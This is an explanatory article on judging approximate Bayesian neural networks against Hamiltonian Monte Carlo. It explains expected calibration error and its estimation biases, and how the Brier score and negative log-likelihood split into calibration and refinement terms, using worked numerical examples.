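# Calibration of approximate Bayesian neural networks against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo: how expected calibration error, Brier score and negative log-likelihood can disagree

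## What is compared when an approximate Bayesian neural network is tested against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo?

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, have a probability distribution instead of single values. It predicts by averaging the outputs of many weight settings, and the settings that best fit the training data and a prior assumption count most. David MacKay and Radford Neal developed the approach in the 1990s, when networks were small. Its main appeal is better-founded confidence, because when plausible networks disagree about an input, their average prediction is less confident than any one network's might be.

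The exact average cannot be computed for a network of practical size, so researchers use approximations that take less computation and need a way to judge them. They can score an approximation's predictions on labelled test data, or compare them with those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow sampling algorithm whose long runs give the best available estimate of the exact average. The two checks are easy to confuse, and papers often present a good test score as evidence of a good approximation.

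### The exact prediction

With weights w, a network that sorts photographs into classes outputs a probability p(y|x,w) for each class y given an input x. Ordinary training searches for one good w, but many other settings may fit the training photographs about as well and give different predictions on new ones.

Bayesian inference keeps all of them and gives each a probability. It starts from a prior p(w), a distribution over weight settings chosen before any data come in. The usual choice is a Gaussian centred on zero, under which small weights are more probable than large ones. The likelihood p(D|w) is the probability that the network with weights w gives to the labels in the training set D. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to get the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data are in:

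p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator p(D) rescales the product so that the total probability is one. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, is the negative log of a likelihood, and weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights, corresponds to a Gaussian prior, as Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues explain in *Laplace Redux* (2021). A network trained with both therefore sits at or near a peak of a posterior. Predicting from that peak is still not Bayesian inference, as Maddox, Garipov and colleagues point out in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019), because it uses only one setting of the weights.

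The Bayesian prediction averages over the whole posterior:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,w) p(w|D) dw

This is the Bayesian model average, also known as the predictive distribution. The integral has one dimension per weight, often millions of them, and no closed form. But anyone who could draw weight settings from the posterior could estimate it by running each sampled network on x and taking the plain mean of the class probabilities. Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020), in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*, give the recipe step by step; the predicted class is then the one with the highest mean. Here it is for one photograph and three sampled networks, with invented numbers:

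| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Network 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Network 3 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Network 1 alone would have predicted "cat" with a confidence (the probability of the top class) of 0.90. The average also puts cat first, but at only 0.65 because network 2 ranks dog first. A careful estimate for a real network takes hundreds of draws rather than three.

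The exact posterior depends on the architecture, prior, likelihood and training set, so a different prior gives a different exact answer. Bayes' rule does not guarantee that the averaged probabilities match how often each class actually occurs. If the prior and likelihood do not match how the data arise (misspecification), the exact average can be systematically wrong. Even when they do match, it can be some way off if data are limited.

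### What the approximate methods put in place of the posterior

Mean-field variational inference gives each weight an independent Gaussian. It then adjusts the means and spreads to bring the joint distribution of the weights as close as possible to the posterior, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell et al., 2015) showed how to do this with ordinary backpropagation, using twice as many parameters as a standard network.

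The Laplace approximation centres one Gaussian on the weights of a trained network and sets its covariance from the curvature of the loss at that point, so the Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply. SWAG, proposed by Maddox and colleagues, also produces a single Gaussian. It keeps stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the usual training algorithm, which works through small random batches of data) running at a high learning rate and fits the Gaussian to the weights that SGD passes through.

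Dropout switches off random units in a network during training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, keep dropout on at prediction time, run the network repeatedly and average the outputs. The approximate posterior therefore consists of copies of one network, each with random units switched off.

Stochastic-gradient samplers are designed to sample from the posterior itself. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, adds noise to each SGD step, scaled so that the weights behave like posterior draws instead of settling at a minimum. SGHMC, which Chen, Fox and Guestrin (2014) introduced in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, adds momentum and a friction term that counteracts the noise from the small batches. Both methods are guaranteed to sample from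 the posterior in the limit as the step size goes to zero, but at the step sizes people use, the samples are somewhat biased.

A deep ensemble is the same architecture trained several times from different random starting points, with the predictions averaged. The procedure doesn't compute an explicit posterior. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, hold that ensembles are a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases, while Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, see a natural Bayesian interpretation. This dispute matters less here because one can measure how close an ensemble's predictions come to those of the exact posterior either way.

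HMC assumes no particular shape for the posterior. It moves the weights along long simulated trajectories, using gradients from the full training set, and accepts or rejects each endpoint by a rule that corrects for the simulation's numerical error. If the run is long enough, the resulting weight settings are draws from the posterior itself, which is why Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call full-data HMC a gold-standard reference in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

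### Scores against labels, distance from the exact prediction

Test data are labelled examples kept out of training. Four measures recur in this literature:

- Accuracy is the share of test inputs whose top class is the true one.
- Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence.
- The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the 0/1 label vector, summed over classes and averaged over test points. If the photograph above shows a cat, the averaged prediction scores 0.35² + 0.28² + 0.07², about 0.21.
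- Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the log of the probability given to the true class, here −ln 0.65, about 0.43. Many papers report it with the sign reversed, as test log-likelihood, so that higher is better.

All four are computed from predictions and labels alone, without reference to the posterior, so they apply just as well to a single ordinary network or a human forecaster.

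Fidelity is the distance between a method's predictions and those that exact inference would give for the same model. Izmailov and colleagues measure it with agreement and total variation. Agreement is the share of test inputs on which two methods pick the same top class. Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between their class probabilities, averaged over test inputs. Both compare predictions with a reference rather than with labels. Because the exact predictions are unavailable, the reference is an estimate of them from a long HMC run.

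Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that the three-network average above is the exact prediction, and that two approximate methods look at the same photograph:

| | Cat, dog, fox | NLL if cat | NLL if dog | Total variation from exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact average | 0.65, 0.28, 0.07 | 0.43 | 1.27 | 0 |
| Method A | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.05 | 3.22 | 0.30 |
| Method B | 0.63, 0.30, 0.07 | 0.46 | 1.20 | 0.02 |

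Method A is a bad copy of the exact prediction, and if the animal is a cat it gets the best score of the three. One label could be luck. But suppose that of all photographs like this one, 95% show cats, 4% dogs and 1% foxes. Then A's expected NLL is 0.22, against 0.49 for the exact average and 0.51 for B, and no amount of extra test data will reverse the order. B is a nearly perfect copy and comes last. The total variation column stays the same whichever animal it is. (Agreement does not separate A from B at all, since all three put cat first.)

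Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, fitted small networks to points scattered around the curve 0.1x³, with no training inputs between −1 and 1. HMC's predictive band widened across that gap, as it should for a flexible model with no data there. Probabilistic backpropagation, an approximate method, produced the same mean curve with a far narrower band. The true curve happens to be almost flat in the gap, so the narrow band fit the test data well, and the approximation had a higher test log-likelihood (−0.25) than HMC (−0.42). On a second dataset, where the curve swung widely through a region with only two training points, the same method scored −106.78 and HMC scored −1.40. The approximation was overconfident on both datasets, but the test log-likelihood showed this only on the second.

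A test score and an HMC run can disagree because the HMC run is inaccurate. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, ruled this out by using linear regression, where the exact posterior is available. They drew 100 points from a line with noise that grew with x, and fitted a model that assumed constant noise. A simple variational approximation matched the posterior almost perfectly. As they increased its variance in steps, it moved away from the posterior, but the test log-likelihood kept rising. The extra uncertainty about the line compensated for the noise that the model left out. For the slope, the exact posterior gave a 95% interval of 0.63 to 1.07, while the best-scoring approximation gave −0.29 to 1.99, so an analyst could no longer rule out a slope of zero. The test score favoured too much uncertainty here, whereas it favoured too little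 in the gap experiment.

Distance from HMC isolates the error of the approximation only if both methods target the same posterior. Izmailov and colleagues turned off data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly altered copies of each image, because the altered copies leave no clean likelihood to sample from. They also replaced batch normalisation, a standard layer that makes the network's output on one training example depend on the others in its batch. Maddox and colleagues note that the combination of weight decay and momentum used in SWAG amounts only to a vague prior. If a method trained with augmentation is far from an HMC run without it, part of that distance comes from the change of model.

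The comparison to use depends on what someone wants to know. Test scores are the right tool for choosing a forecaster. For log-likelihood, Deshpande and colleagues explain that with enough test data, the model with the higher value makes predictions closer, in KL divergence, to the distribution that generated the data. Closeness to a posterior doesn't matter for that purpose. Much of the recent case for sampling methods rests on test scores. Sommer and Rügamer collect results in which samplers match or beat deep ensembles and other strong baselines, for example a test log-likelihood of −0.26 against −0.30 on the CIFAR-10 image benchmark. These results are good evidence that the samplers predict well, but they don't show how close the samplers come to the posterior.

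Fidelity matters once the claim is about Bayesian inference, for example that a certain prior is poor or that BNNs cope badly with corrupted images. A disappointing score from a mean-field network could come from the model or from the approximation, and Yao and colleagues argue that test metrics conflate the two. They therefore built datasets on which the HMC prediction is itself well calibrated, so that a good score and a good approximation should go together. Even there, the two matched only loosely. SGHMC, which tended to overstate the uncertainty, had a slightly higher test log-likelihood than HMC (−1.27 against −1.40), though the gap was within the spread of the results.

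## What does expected calibration error measure, and how reliably can it be estimated?

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. If acc(p) is the share of correct predictions among those with confidence p, perfect calibration means that acc(p) = p for every p. The calibration error is the average of |acc(p) − p| over the model's predictions.

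Nobody can compute that average directly from test data, because confidence is a continuous number. A test set may contain a single prediction with confidence 0.8137, and one right or wrong answer is not enough to estimate acc(0.8137). Researchers usually pool predictions with similar confidence, which causes most of the problems with ECE.

### The binned estimate

ECE under that name comes from Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015), in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, who needed a way to test a method for correcting the probabilities of two-class classifiers. They sorted the predictions into ten bins and compared the mean predicted probability in each bin with the fraction of positive cases. Guo and colleagues applied the idea to networks with many classes by keeping only the top class. The confidence takes the place of the predicted probability,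 and the outcome is whether the prediction was right. They cut the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width and computed

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here N is the total number of predictions, n_b is the number in bin b, acc(b) is the share of those that are correct, and conf(b) is their mean confidence. By 2020 the most popular setting was 15 equal-width bins, according to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020).

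Ten invented predictions and three occupied bins are enough to do the sum by hand:

| Bin | Confidences | Share of predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.48 (wrong), 0.56 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.50 | −0.02 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 1.00 | +0.30 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.85 (wrong), 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.80 | −0.13 |

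The ECE is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.13, or 0.159. This value depends heavily on the choice of bins. If all ten predictions go into one bin, the accuracy is 0.80, the mean confidence is 0.779 and the ECE drops to 0.021. If every prediction gets its own bin, the ECE is 0.287. Ten predictions are far too few for a real estimate, but the same dependence appears on test sets of thousands of predictions.

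Guo and colleagues used expected calibration error to show that neural networks had become overconfident. On CIFAR-100, an image benchmark with 100 classes, the average confidence of a 5-layer network closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but far more confident than its accuracy justified. They attribute this to training, which can still lower the loss by raising confidence once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly. They also found a fix that takes little compute, called temperature scaling. It divides the network's raw outputs by a single number, fitted on held-out data, before turning them into probabilities. This changes the confidence but never the predicted class.

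### What the variants change

Dropping the absolute value gives the signed ECE, which *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) uses to compare Bayesian methods. With accuracy minus confidence in each bin, a positive value means that the model is mostly underconfident and a negative value that it is mostly overconfident. The table above gives +0.021. The choice of bins doesn't affect this number, because the weighted sum always equals overall accuracy minus mean confidence. Opposite errors therefore cancel, so the invented model has a signed ECE close to zero despite being badly underconfident in one bin and overconfident in another. For this reason, the paper always reports the signed and ordinary ECE together. In its experiments the two usually had nearly the same magnitude, since most models were overconfident or underconfident almost everywhere.

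In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) measure the direction of the calibration error without this cancellation by splitting the error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part that add up to the total. In the table, those parts are 0.069 and 0.090.

A second change concerns where the bins lie. Modern networks are so confident that one or two of the equal-width bins typically contribute most of the ECE, as Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*. Their adaptive calibration error uses equal-mass bins, each holding the same number of predictions. They varied the number of bins from 10 to 50 and checked how well the resulting rankings of correction methods agreed. The mean rank correlation was 0.59 with equal-mass bins and 0.37 with equal-width ones, so the choice of bin number did less damage to the equal-mass rankings.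 (Their version also treats every class separately. Other papers apply equal-mass bins to the top class only.)

The classwise error, which Nixon and colleagues call static calibration error, computes a binned error for each class's probability and averages over classes. In an example from *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019), a system gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. Top-class ECE includes only the 50%, although the 10% may matter most.

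When there are hundreds of classes, however, nearly all the probabilities are tiny and they dominate the average. Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) reports that a widely used implementation of static calibration error computes a different quantity from the one defined in the original paper, so two published values under the same name may not be comparable.

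The strictest definition requires calibration of the whole probability vector. Among all inputs that receive the forecast 0.65 cat, 0.28 dog and 0.07 fox, 65% should be cats, 28% dogs and 7% foxes. Binning is impractical with more than a few classes because the number of possible vectors grows too quickly. Kernel estimates, which average over nearby forecasts and weight the nearest most heavily, converge with unlimited data, but according to *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025), it remains unclear how to choose the best estimator for a finite test set.

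For the top class alone there are several ways to avoid bins:

- Smooth ECE, from Błasiok and Nakkiran, replaces the bins with kernel smoothing and chooses the width of the smoothing window automatically.
- Kernel density estimates also smooth over neighbouring confidences, but the user has to choose the width.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov error sorts predictions by confidence and keeps a running total of outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus confidence. The largest absolute value of this total, divided by the number of predictions, is the error. For the ten predictions above it is 0.086, which the total reaches after the fifth prediction.

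These are different quantities, and they need not order a set of models in the same way. Nixon and colleagues took one network trained on CIFAR-10, corrected its probabilities with eight methods, and ranked the results under 32 variants of calibration error. Six of the eight methods came first under at least one variant. Their results on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, include an outright reversal. The correction method there was histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin on held-out data, either for all classes together or for each class separately:

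| | No correction | Histogram binning | Histogram binning by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.067 | 0.015 | 0.083 |
| ECE computed by class | 0.224 | 0.181 | 0.156 |

Under ordinary ECE, the by-class correction made the network worse than no correction, but under the by-class measure it was the best of the three methods. Each method did best on the measure constructed in the same way. A claim that one method is "better calibrated" than another therefore needs to specify the ECE variant.

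### What a low ECE leaves out

A scoring rule is proper if its expected value is best when the forecast equals the true probabilities, and strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. ECE is not strictly proper, because the true probabilities have a calibration error of zero but so do many worse forecasts. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset of half dogs and half cats, where a model that outputs 0.5 for every image is calibrated but useless. *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery*, a calibration study of neural networks that predict the activity of molecules, classes calibration errors as improper scores because they leave out refinement, which is how well the forecasts separate cases with different outcomes.

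ECE also leaves out the probabilities of every class except the top one. Swapping the dog and fox probabilities on every photograph that a model labels as a cat would not change the ECE, but it would matter to anyone who needed to know what the animal was if it wasn't a cat. Nixon and colleagues found that the problem grows when labels are noisy. Models trained on such data are less confident, so the true class is more often the second or third choice.

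### Cancellation makes the estimate too low

Nixon and colleagues constructed an example in which expected calibration error (ECE) fails. A two-class model makes 450 predictions with confidence 0.52, all wrong, and 550 with confidence 0.58, all right. The true accuracies at those confidences are 0 and 1, so the calibration error is about 0.47. But with ten equal-width bins, all the predictions fall in one bin with accuracy 0.550 and mean confidence 0.553, so the ECE is 0.003.

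Kumar and colleagues proved that this kind of error always goes one way. With unlimited data, a binned estimate is never larger than the true calibration error, because averaging within a bin can cancel opposite errors but can't create new ones. They also looked for the effect in a real network. They corrected an ImageNet model with Platt scaling, a relative of temperature scaling, and measured its calibration with more and more bins on 25,000 images. With 15 bins the error appeared to be about 0.02, and they concluded from the finer bins that it was at least twice that. (They used the squared version of the error, which averages squared gaps and takes the root, but report the same pattern for ECE.)

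Cancellation may matter less for a typical network than the extreme example suggests. A model that is overconfident at every level of confidence has no underconfidence to offset its overconfidence, and Seligmann and colleagues found that most models they tested were close to this case.

### Chance makes the estimate too high

With a finite test set there is an error in the other direction. Take a bin with n test points and a true accuracy of p, and let the model's confidence there be exactly p. The number of correct predictions still varies from one test set to the next, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The observed accuracy therefore scatters around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). Because ECE uses the absolute gap, a bin that comes out too high and a bin that comes out too low both add to the total. The average absolute value of a normally distributed error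 is √(2/π), about 0.8, times its standard deviation, so chance alone produces a gap of about

√(2p(1−p) / (πn)).

If a perfectly calibrated model has a true accuracy of 0.9 in each of 15 equally filled bins, its expected ECE is about 0.009 on 10,000 test points (about 667 per bin) and about 0.029 on 1,000, even though its true calibration error is zero. If all 1,000 predictions fell into one bin, the expected ECE would be only about 0.008, so a less informative forecaster can get a lower ECE than a sharper one when both are perfectly calibrated.

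*Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026) gives the general formula for a perfectly calibrated model, which weights each bin by its share of the test points:

expected ECE = (1/N) · √(2/π) · Σ_b √(n_b · p_b(1−p_b))

This noise floor grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of bins to test points. Using four times as many bins roughly doubles it, as does using a quarter as many test points. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) proves that if the number of points per bin stays bounded, the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model stays above a fixed positive number no matter how large the test set is.

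Roelofs and colleagues used simulations to measure the bias of ECE estimators. They fitted smooth curves to the confidences and accuracies of ten real image classifiers, computed the true calibration error from the curves, and then applied the estimators to artificial test sets. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, as expected. If a bin has a true gap of 0.10 and a chance error of 0.01, the chance error raises the measured gap about as often as it lowers it and mostly averages out. If the true gap is zero, every chance error counts as miscalibration. Subtracting the noise floor from an observed ECE would therefore overcorrect a badly calibrated model.

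They also asked how large a test set has to be to show that a model is miscalibrated. Detecting a miscalibration of 2% took more than 10,000 test points, and with fewer than 500 points the miscalibration had to exceed 10% to be detected. The bias also affected the choice of correction method. For each of the ten classifiers, they selected one of three methods using the standard ECE, then repeated the selection using their best estimate of the true error. The two selections matched for 3 of the 10 classifiers.

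For a comparison of methods the important point is that the noise floor is different for each of them. It depends on how accurate the model is and on how its confidences are spread. Consider two perfectly calibrated models on the same 10,000 test points:

| | Confidences | Accuracy | Expected ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9,000 predictions at 0.99, and 200 each at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.003 |
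| Model B | One sixth of the predictions at each of the same six values | 0.75 | 0.007 |

Model B looks more than twice as badly calibrated as model A. On 1,000 test points the figures would be 0.010 and 0.023. This example is exaggerated, because the methods in one BNN comparison usually have similar accuracy. They often differ in confidence, though, and a method that moves predictions out of the most confident bin raises its own noise floor.

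Reported differences in ECE should be compared with these magnitudes. On CIFAR-100, for instance, David (2025) reports in *Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* a mean ECE of 0.096 for ordinary trained networks, 0.028 after temperature scaling and 0.013 for a new Laplace-type method. On a test set of 10,000 images, 0.096 is too large to be due to chance, while 0.013 is close to what a perfectly calibrated model could show.

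Simulation can estimate the noise floor of a model's ECE without the formula. Each run marks every prediction right with probability equal to its confidence, and wrong otherwise, then computes the ECE. The average over a few thousand runs is the ECE to expect from a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences. An observed ECE within the range of the simulated values is not evidence of miscalibration.

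### Estimators with less bias

The oldest correction comes from weather forecasting and applies to the squared calibration error. In a bin b with n_b points and true accuracy p, chance error adds about p(1−p)/n_b to the expected squared gap, so the debiased estimator subtracts acc(b)(1−acc(b))/(n_b−1) from the measured one. The remaining errors can be positive or negative and partly cancel across bins, which reduces the amount of test data needed. Kumar and colleagues proved that, for a fixed true error, the plain estimate needs test points in proportion to the number of bins, while the debiased estimate needs them in proportion to the square root of that number.

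The correction doesn't carry over exactly to ordinary ECE, because the absolute value is harder to correct than the square. Kumar and colleagues offer only a heuristic for ordinary ECE. For the squared version, *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives a confidence interval from a debiased estimator whose distribution approaches a normal distribution as the test set grows.

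Roelofs and colleagues proposed a different fix, which chooses the number of bins from the data. Accuracy should rise with confidence, so their sweep estimator adds equal-mass bins as long as accuracy increases from bin to bin, and stops when noise breaks the order. It had the least bias on models with realistic miscalibration, while the debiased estimator did better on models that were close to perfectly calibrated. The sweep estimator also matched the better choice of correction method in 7 of 10 cases, compared with 3 for the standard ECE. Using equal-mass bins is the easiest of these improvements to adopt, and it reduced the bias of every binned estimator they tried.

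Work in 2026 has concentrated on avoiding bins. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) develops an estimator based on ranks. It also confirms that the bias of the squared binned error disappears only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of test points.

V-ECE, the estimator of Berta and colleagues, is based on the observation that a model's calibration error is the most one could gain by correcting its probabilities. For the top class, it splits the test set into five parts and uses four of them to fit a correction that predicts the true accuracy from the confidence. For each prediction in the fifth part, it subtracts the confidence from the outcome (1 if the prediction is correct, 0 if not) and flips the sign of the difference if the correction puts the true accuracy below the confidence. It repeats this with each part held out in turn and averages the results.

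If the correction has the right direction for every prediction, the average of these numbers is exactly the calibration error. If it has the wrong direction for some predictions, the average is too low. Chance does not raise the average in expectation, because the outcomes in the fifth part did not influence the choice of sign. Ordinary ECE is the same calculation with one sign per bin, but each sign comes from the same outcomes that are averaged, so every bin contributes a positive amount even when there is no real miscalibration.

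Berta and colleagues tested estimators of calibration error on predictions from 344 real classifiers for tabular data. They replaced the true labels with artificial ones drawn from a known calibration curve, so they could compare each estimate with the true error. In the two-class case, most estimators that used the same points for fitting and evaluation overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials. The versions of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%. V-ECE tended to underestimate instead, and its estimate was typically 84% of the true two-class error. They also prove that no estimator can be unbiased in general, even in the simplest setting.

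The advantage over plain binning is smaller than those percentages suggest. Top-class calibration is a two-class problem, because each prediction is either right or wrong, and on the two-class absolute error the standard V-ECE only matched ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins. The estimators that reuse the test points ranked the eight classifiers for each dataset better than V-ECE did. One likely reason is that a bias shared by all eight doesn't affect their order. V-ECE was clearly better when the error covered every class, where the existing kernel estimator overestimated the error in 99% of the trials. The tests used tabular classifiers, many of them already well calibrated, and Berta and colleagues caution that other kinds of model may be miscalibrated in different ways.

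## What do the Brier score and negative log-likelihood measure that calibration error does not?

The Brier score and NLL each contain a calibration error and a second term that measures refinement, which ECE would omit even if it were estimated perfectly.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a number to a single forecast and its outcome. ECE isn't a scoring rule, because it needs a group of predictions. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to grade weather forecasters in a way that gave them no reason to hedge, that is, to forecast something other than what they expected in order to get a better grade.

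Some seemingly reasonable scores reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.7 and the score is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so higher is better. An honest forecast of 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a forecast of certain rain scores 0.70. Under the Brier score, which is the squared error summed over both outcomes, lower is better, and the honest forecast averages 0.42 while the certain one averages 0.60.

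Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if s(q, q) ≤ s(p, q) for every p and q, where s(p, q) is the expected score of the forecast p when the true class probabilities are q, and lower is better. The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 0.7 gets the same accuracy by forecasting 0.51 or 0.99. The Brier score and NLL are both strictly proper.

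Gneiting and Raftery trace the logarithmic score, which is NLL with the sign reversed, to work by the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy worked out in 1956 which scores are proper when the number of outcomes is finite. Every strictly concave function of the class probabilities generates a strictly proper score, so there are infinitely many such scores. The Brier score and NLL are the two in common use.

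### Noise plus distance

The expected value of either score splits into a part that no forecaster can avoid and a distance between the forecast and the truth. For NLL, the expected score is −Σ_k q_k ln p_k. Subtracting and adding Σ_k q_k ln q_k gives

expected NLL = −Σ_k q_k ln q_k + Σ_k q_k ln(q_k / p_k).

The first sum is the entropy of the true probabilities, and the second is the KL divergence of the forecast from them. For the Brier score, let y_k be 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Since y_k² = y_k and the mean of y_k is q_k, the expected value of (p_k − y_k)² is p_k² − 2p_k q_k + q_k. That equals (p_k − q_k)² + q_k(1 − q_k), so

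expected Brier score = Σ_k q_k(1 − q_k) + Σ_k (p_k − q_k)².

In both formulas the distance is zero only if p = q, which proves that both scores are strictly proper.

In the first section's example, 95% of the photographs show cats, 4% dogs and 1% foxes. Method A forecast exactly these probabilities, so its expected NLL of 0.22 consists entirely of entropy. The average of the three networks' forecasts (0.65, 0.28, 0.07) has an expected NLL equal to the same entropy plus a KL divergence of 0.26. The expected Brier score is the sum of noise, which is 0.10 for both forecasts, and the squared distance from the true probabilities, which is 0 for A and 0.15 for the average.

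With real data nobody knows the noise term, so a score means little on its own. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, point out that a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15 could be nearly perfect on a noisy task or poor on an easy one. The difference between two models' scores on the same test set avoids this problem because the noise term cancels. Gneiting and Raftery warn that it doesn't cancel when the scores come from different sets of cases.

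### Calibration and refinement

The true probabilities q are unknown, but one can observe the class frequencies among inputs that receive the same forecast. Take all inputs for which a model outputs the vector p, and let c be the class frequencies among them. Within this group the outcomes are distributed according to c, so the formulas above hold with c in place of q. Averaging over all the groups gives

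expected score = average distance from p to c + average noise of c.

The first term is the score's calibration error, measured as a squared distance for Brier and a KL divergence for NLL. If it is computed for the top class alone, with the absolute gap as the distance, it becomes the quantity that ECE estimates. The second term is the refinement error, which ECE does not measure. It is low when the forecasts sort the inputs into groups whose outcomes are nearly certain, and high when every group has mixed outcomes.

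Brier saw the need for something like the second term. The 1950 paper notes that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to show how useful the forecasts are, and that the most useful ones are generally those near 0 or 1. Sanders wrote down the two-term split for the Brier score in 1963. In 1973, Murphy split the refinement error further:

refinement error = uncertainty − resolution

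Uncertainty is the noise of the overall class frequencies, which depends only on the test set. Resolution is the average distance between those overall frequencies and the frequencies c in each group, so it is larger when the forecasts separate inputs with different class frequencies. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) proved that the same decomposition holds for every strictly proper score.

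Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, computes the terms of the decomposition without a distance formula. The method replaces each forecast with the observed frequencies in its group and scores the new forecasts. The drop in the score is the calibration error, and the new score is the refinement error. Scoring the base rate as a forecast gives the uncertainty.

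This procedure works for weather forecasters who use only a few round probabilities. A neural network almost never outputs the same vector twice, so every input would form its own group, the replacement forecasts would fit the labels perfectly, and the refinement error would be zero. If one bins the forecasts instead, Murphy's terms no longer add up exactly to the score, because forecasts within a bin differ. Siegert's score differences still add up to the score, but the size of each term depends on the recalibration method.

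### A useless forecaster with an ECE of zero

Suppose two kinds of input are equally common, and the probability of class 1 is 0.9 for the first kind and 0.1 for the second. One model forecasts 0.5 for every input. Another distinguishes the two kinds but is underconfident, forecasting 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second.

| | Always 0.5 | 0.8 or 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.50 | 0.20 |
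| of which calibration | 0 | 0.02 |
| of which refinement | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| NLL | 0.693 | 0.362 |
| of which calibration | 0 | 0.037 |
| of which refinement | 0.693 | 0.325 |

The first model has the best possible ECE because half of all inputs belong to class 1, as it forecasts. Its whole Brier score is refinement error. The second model is right 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.8, so its ECE is 0.10. This miscalibration adds 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 to its Brier score, but distinguishing the two kinds of input lowers the score by 0.32. The remaining 0.18 is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, which comes from label noise. Even a model that knew the true probabilities would have this error.

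Ranking by ECE alone puts the useless model first. The problem is general because, as Bröcker notes, forecasting the base rate for every input is always calibrated. ECE is little help in comparing models whose refinement differs, but it can still be informative when their refinement is about the same, which is often roughly true of several approximate methods applied to one architecture.

### Where the Brier score and NLL disagree

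Both scores give the true probabilities the best expected score, but they can rank two imperfect forecasts differently. The table below compares two-class models that are all 90% accurate, each of which gives all its predictions the same confidence. Their refinement error is identical (0.18 for Brier and 0.325 for NLL), so the models differ only in calibration.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
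|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.260 | 0.441 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.325 |
| 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.193 | 0.409 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.196 | 0.470 |
| 0.9999 | 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.921 |

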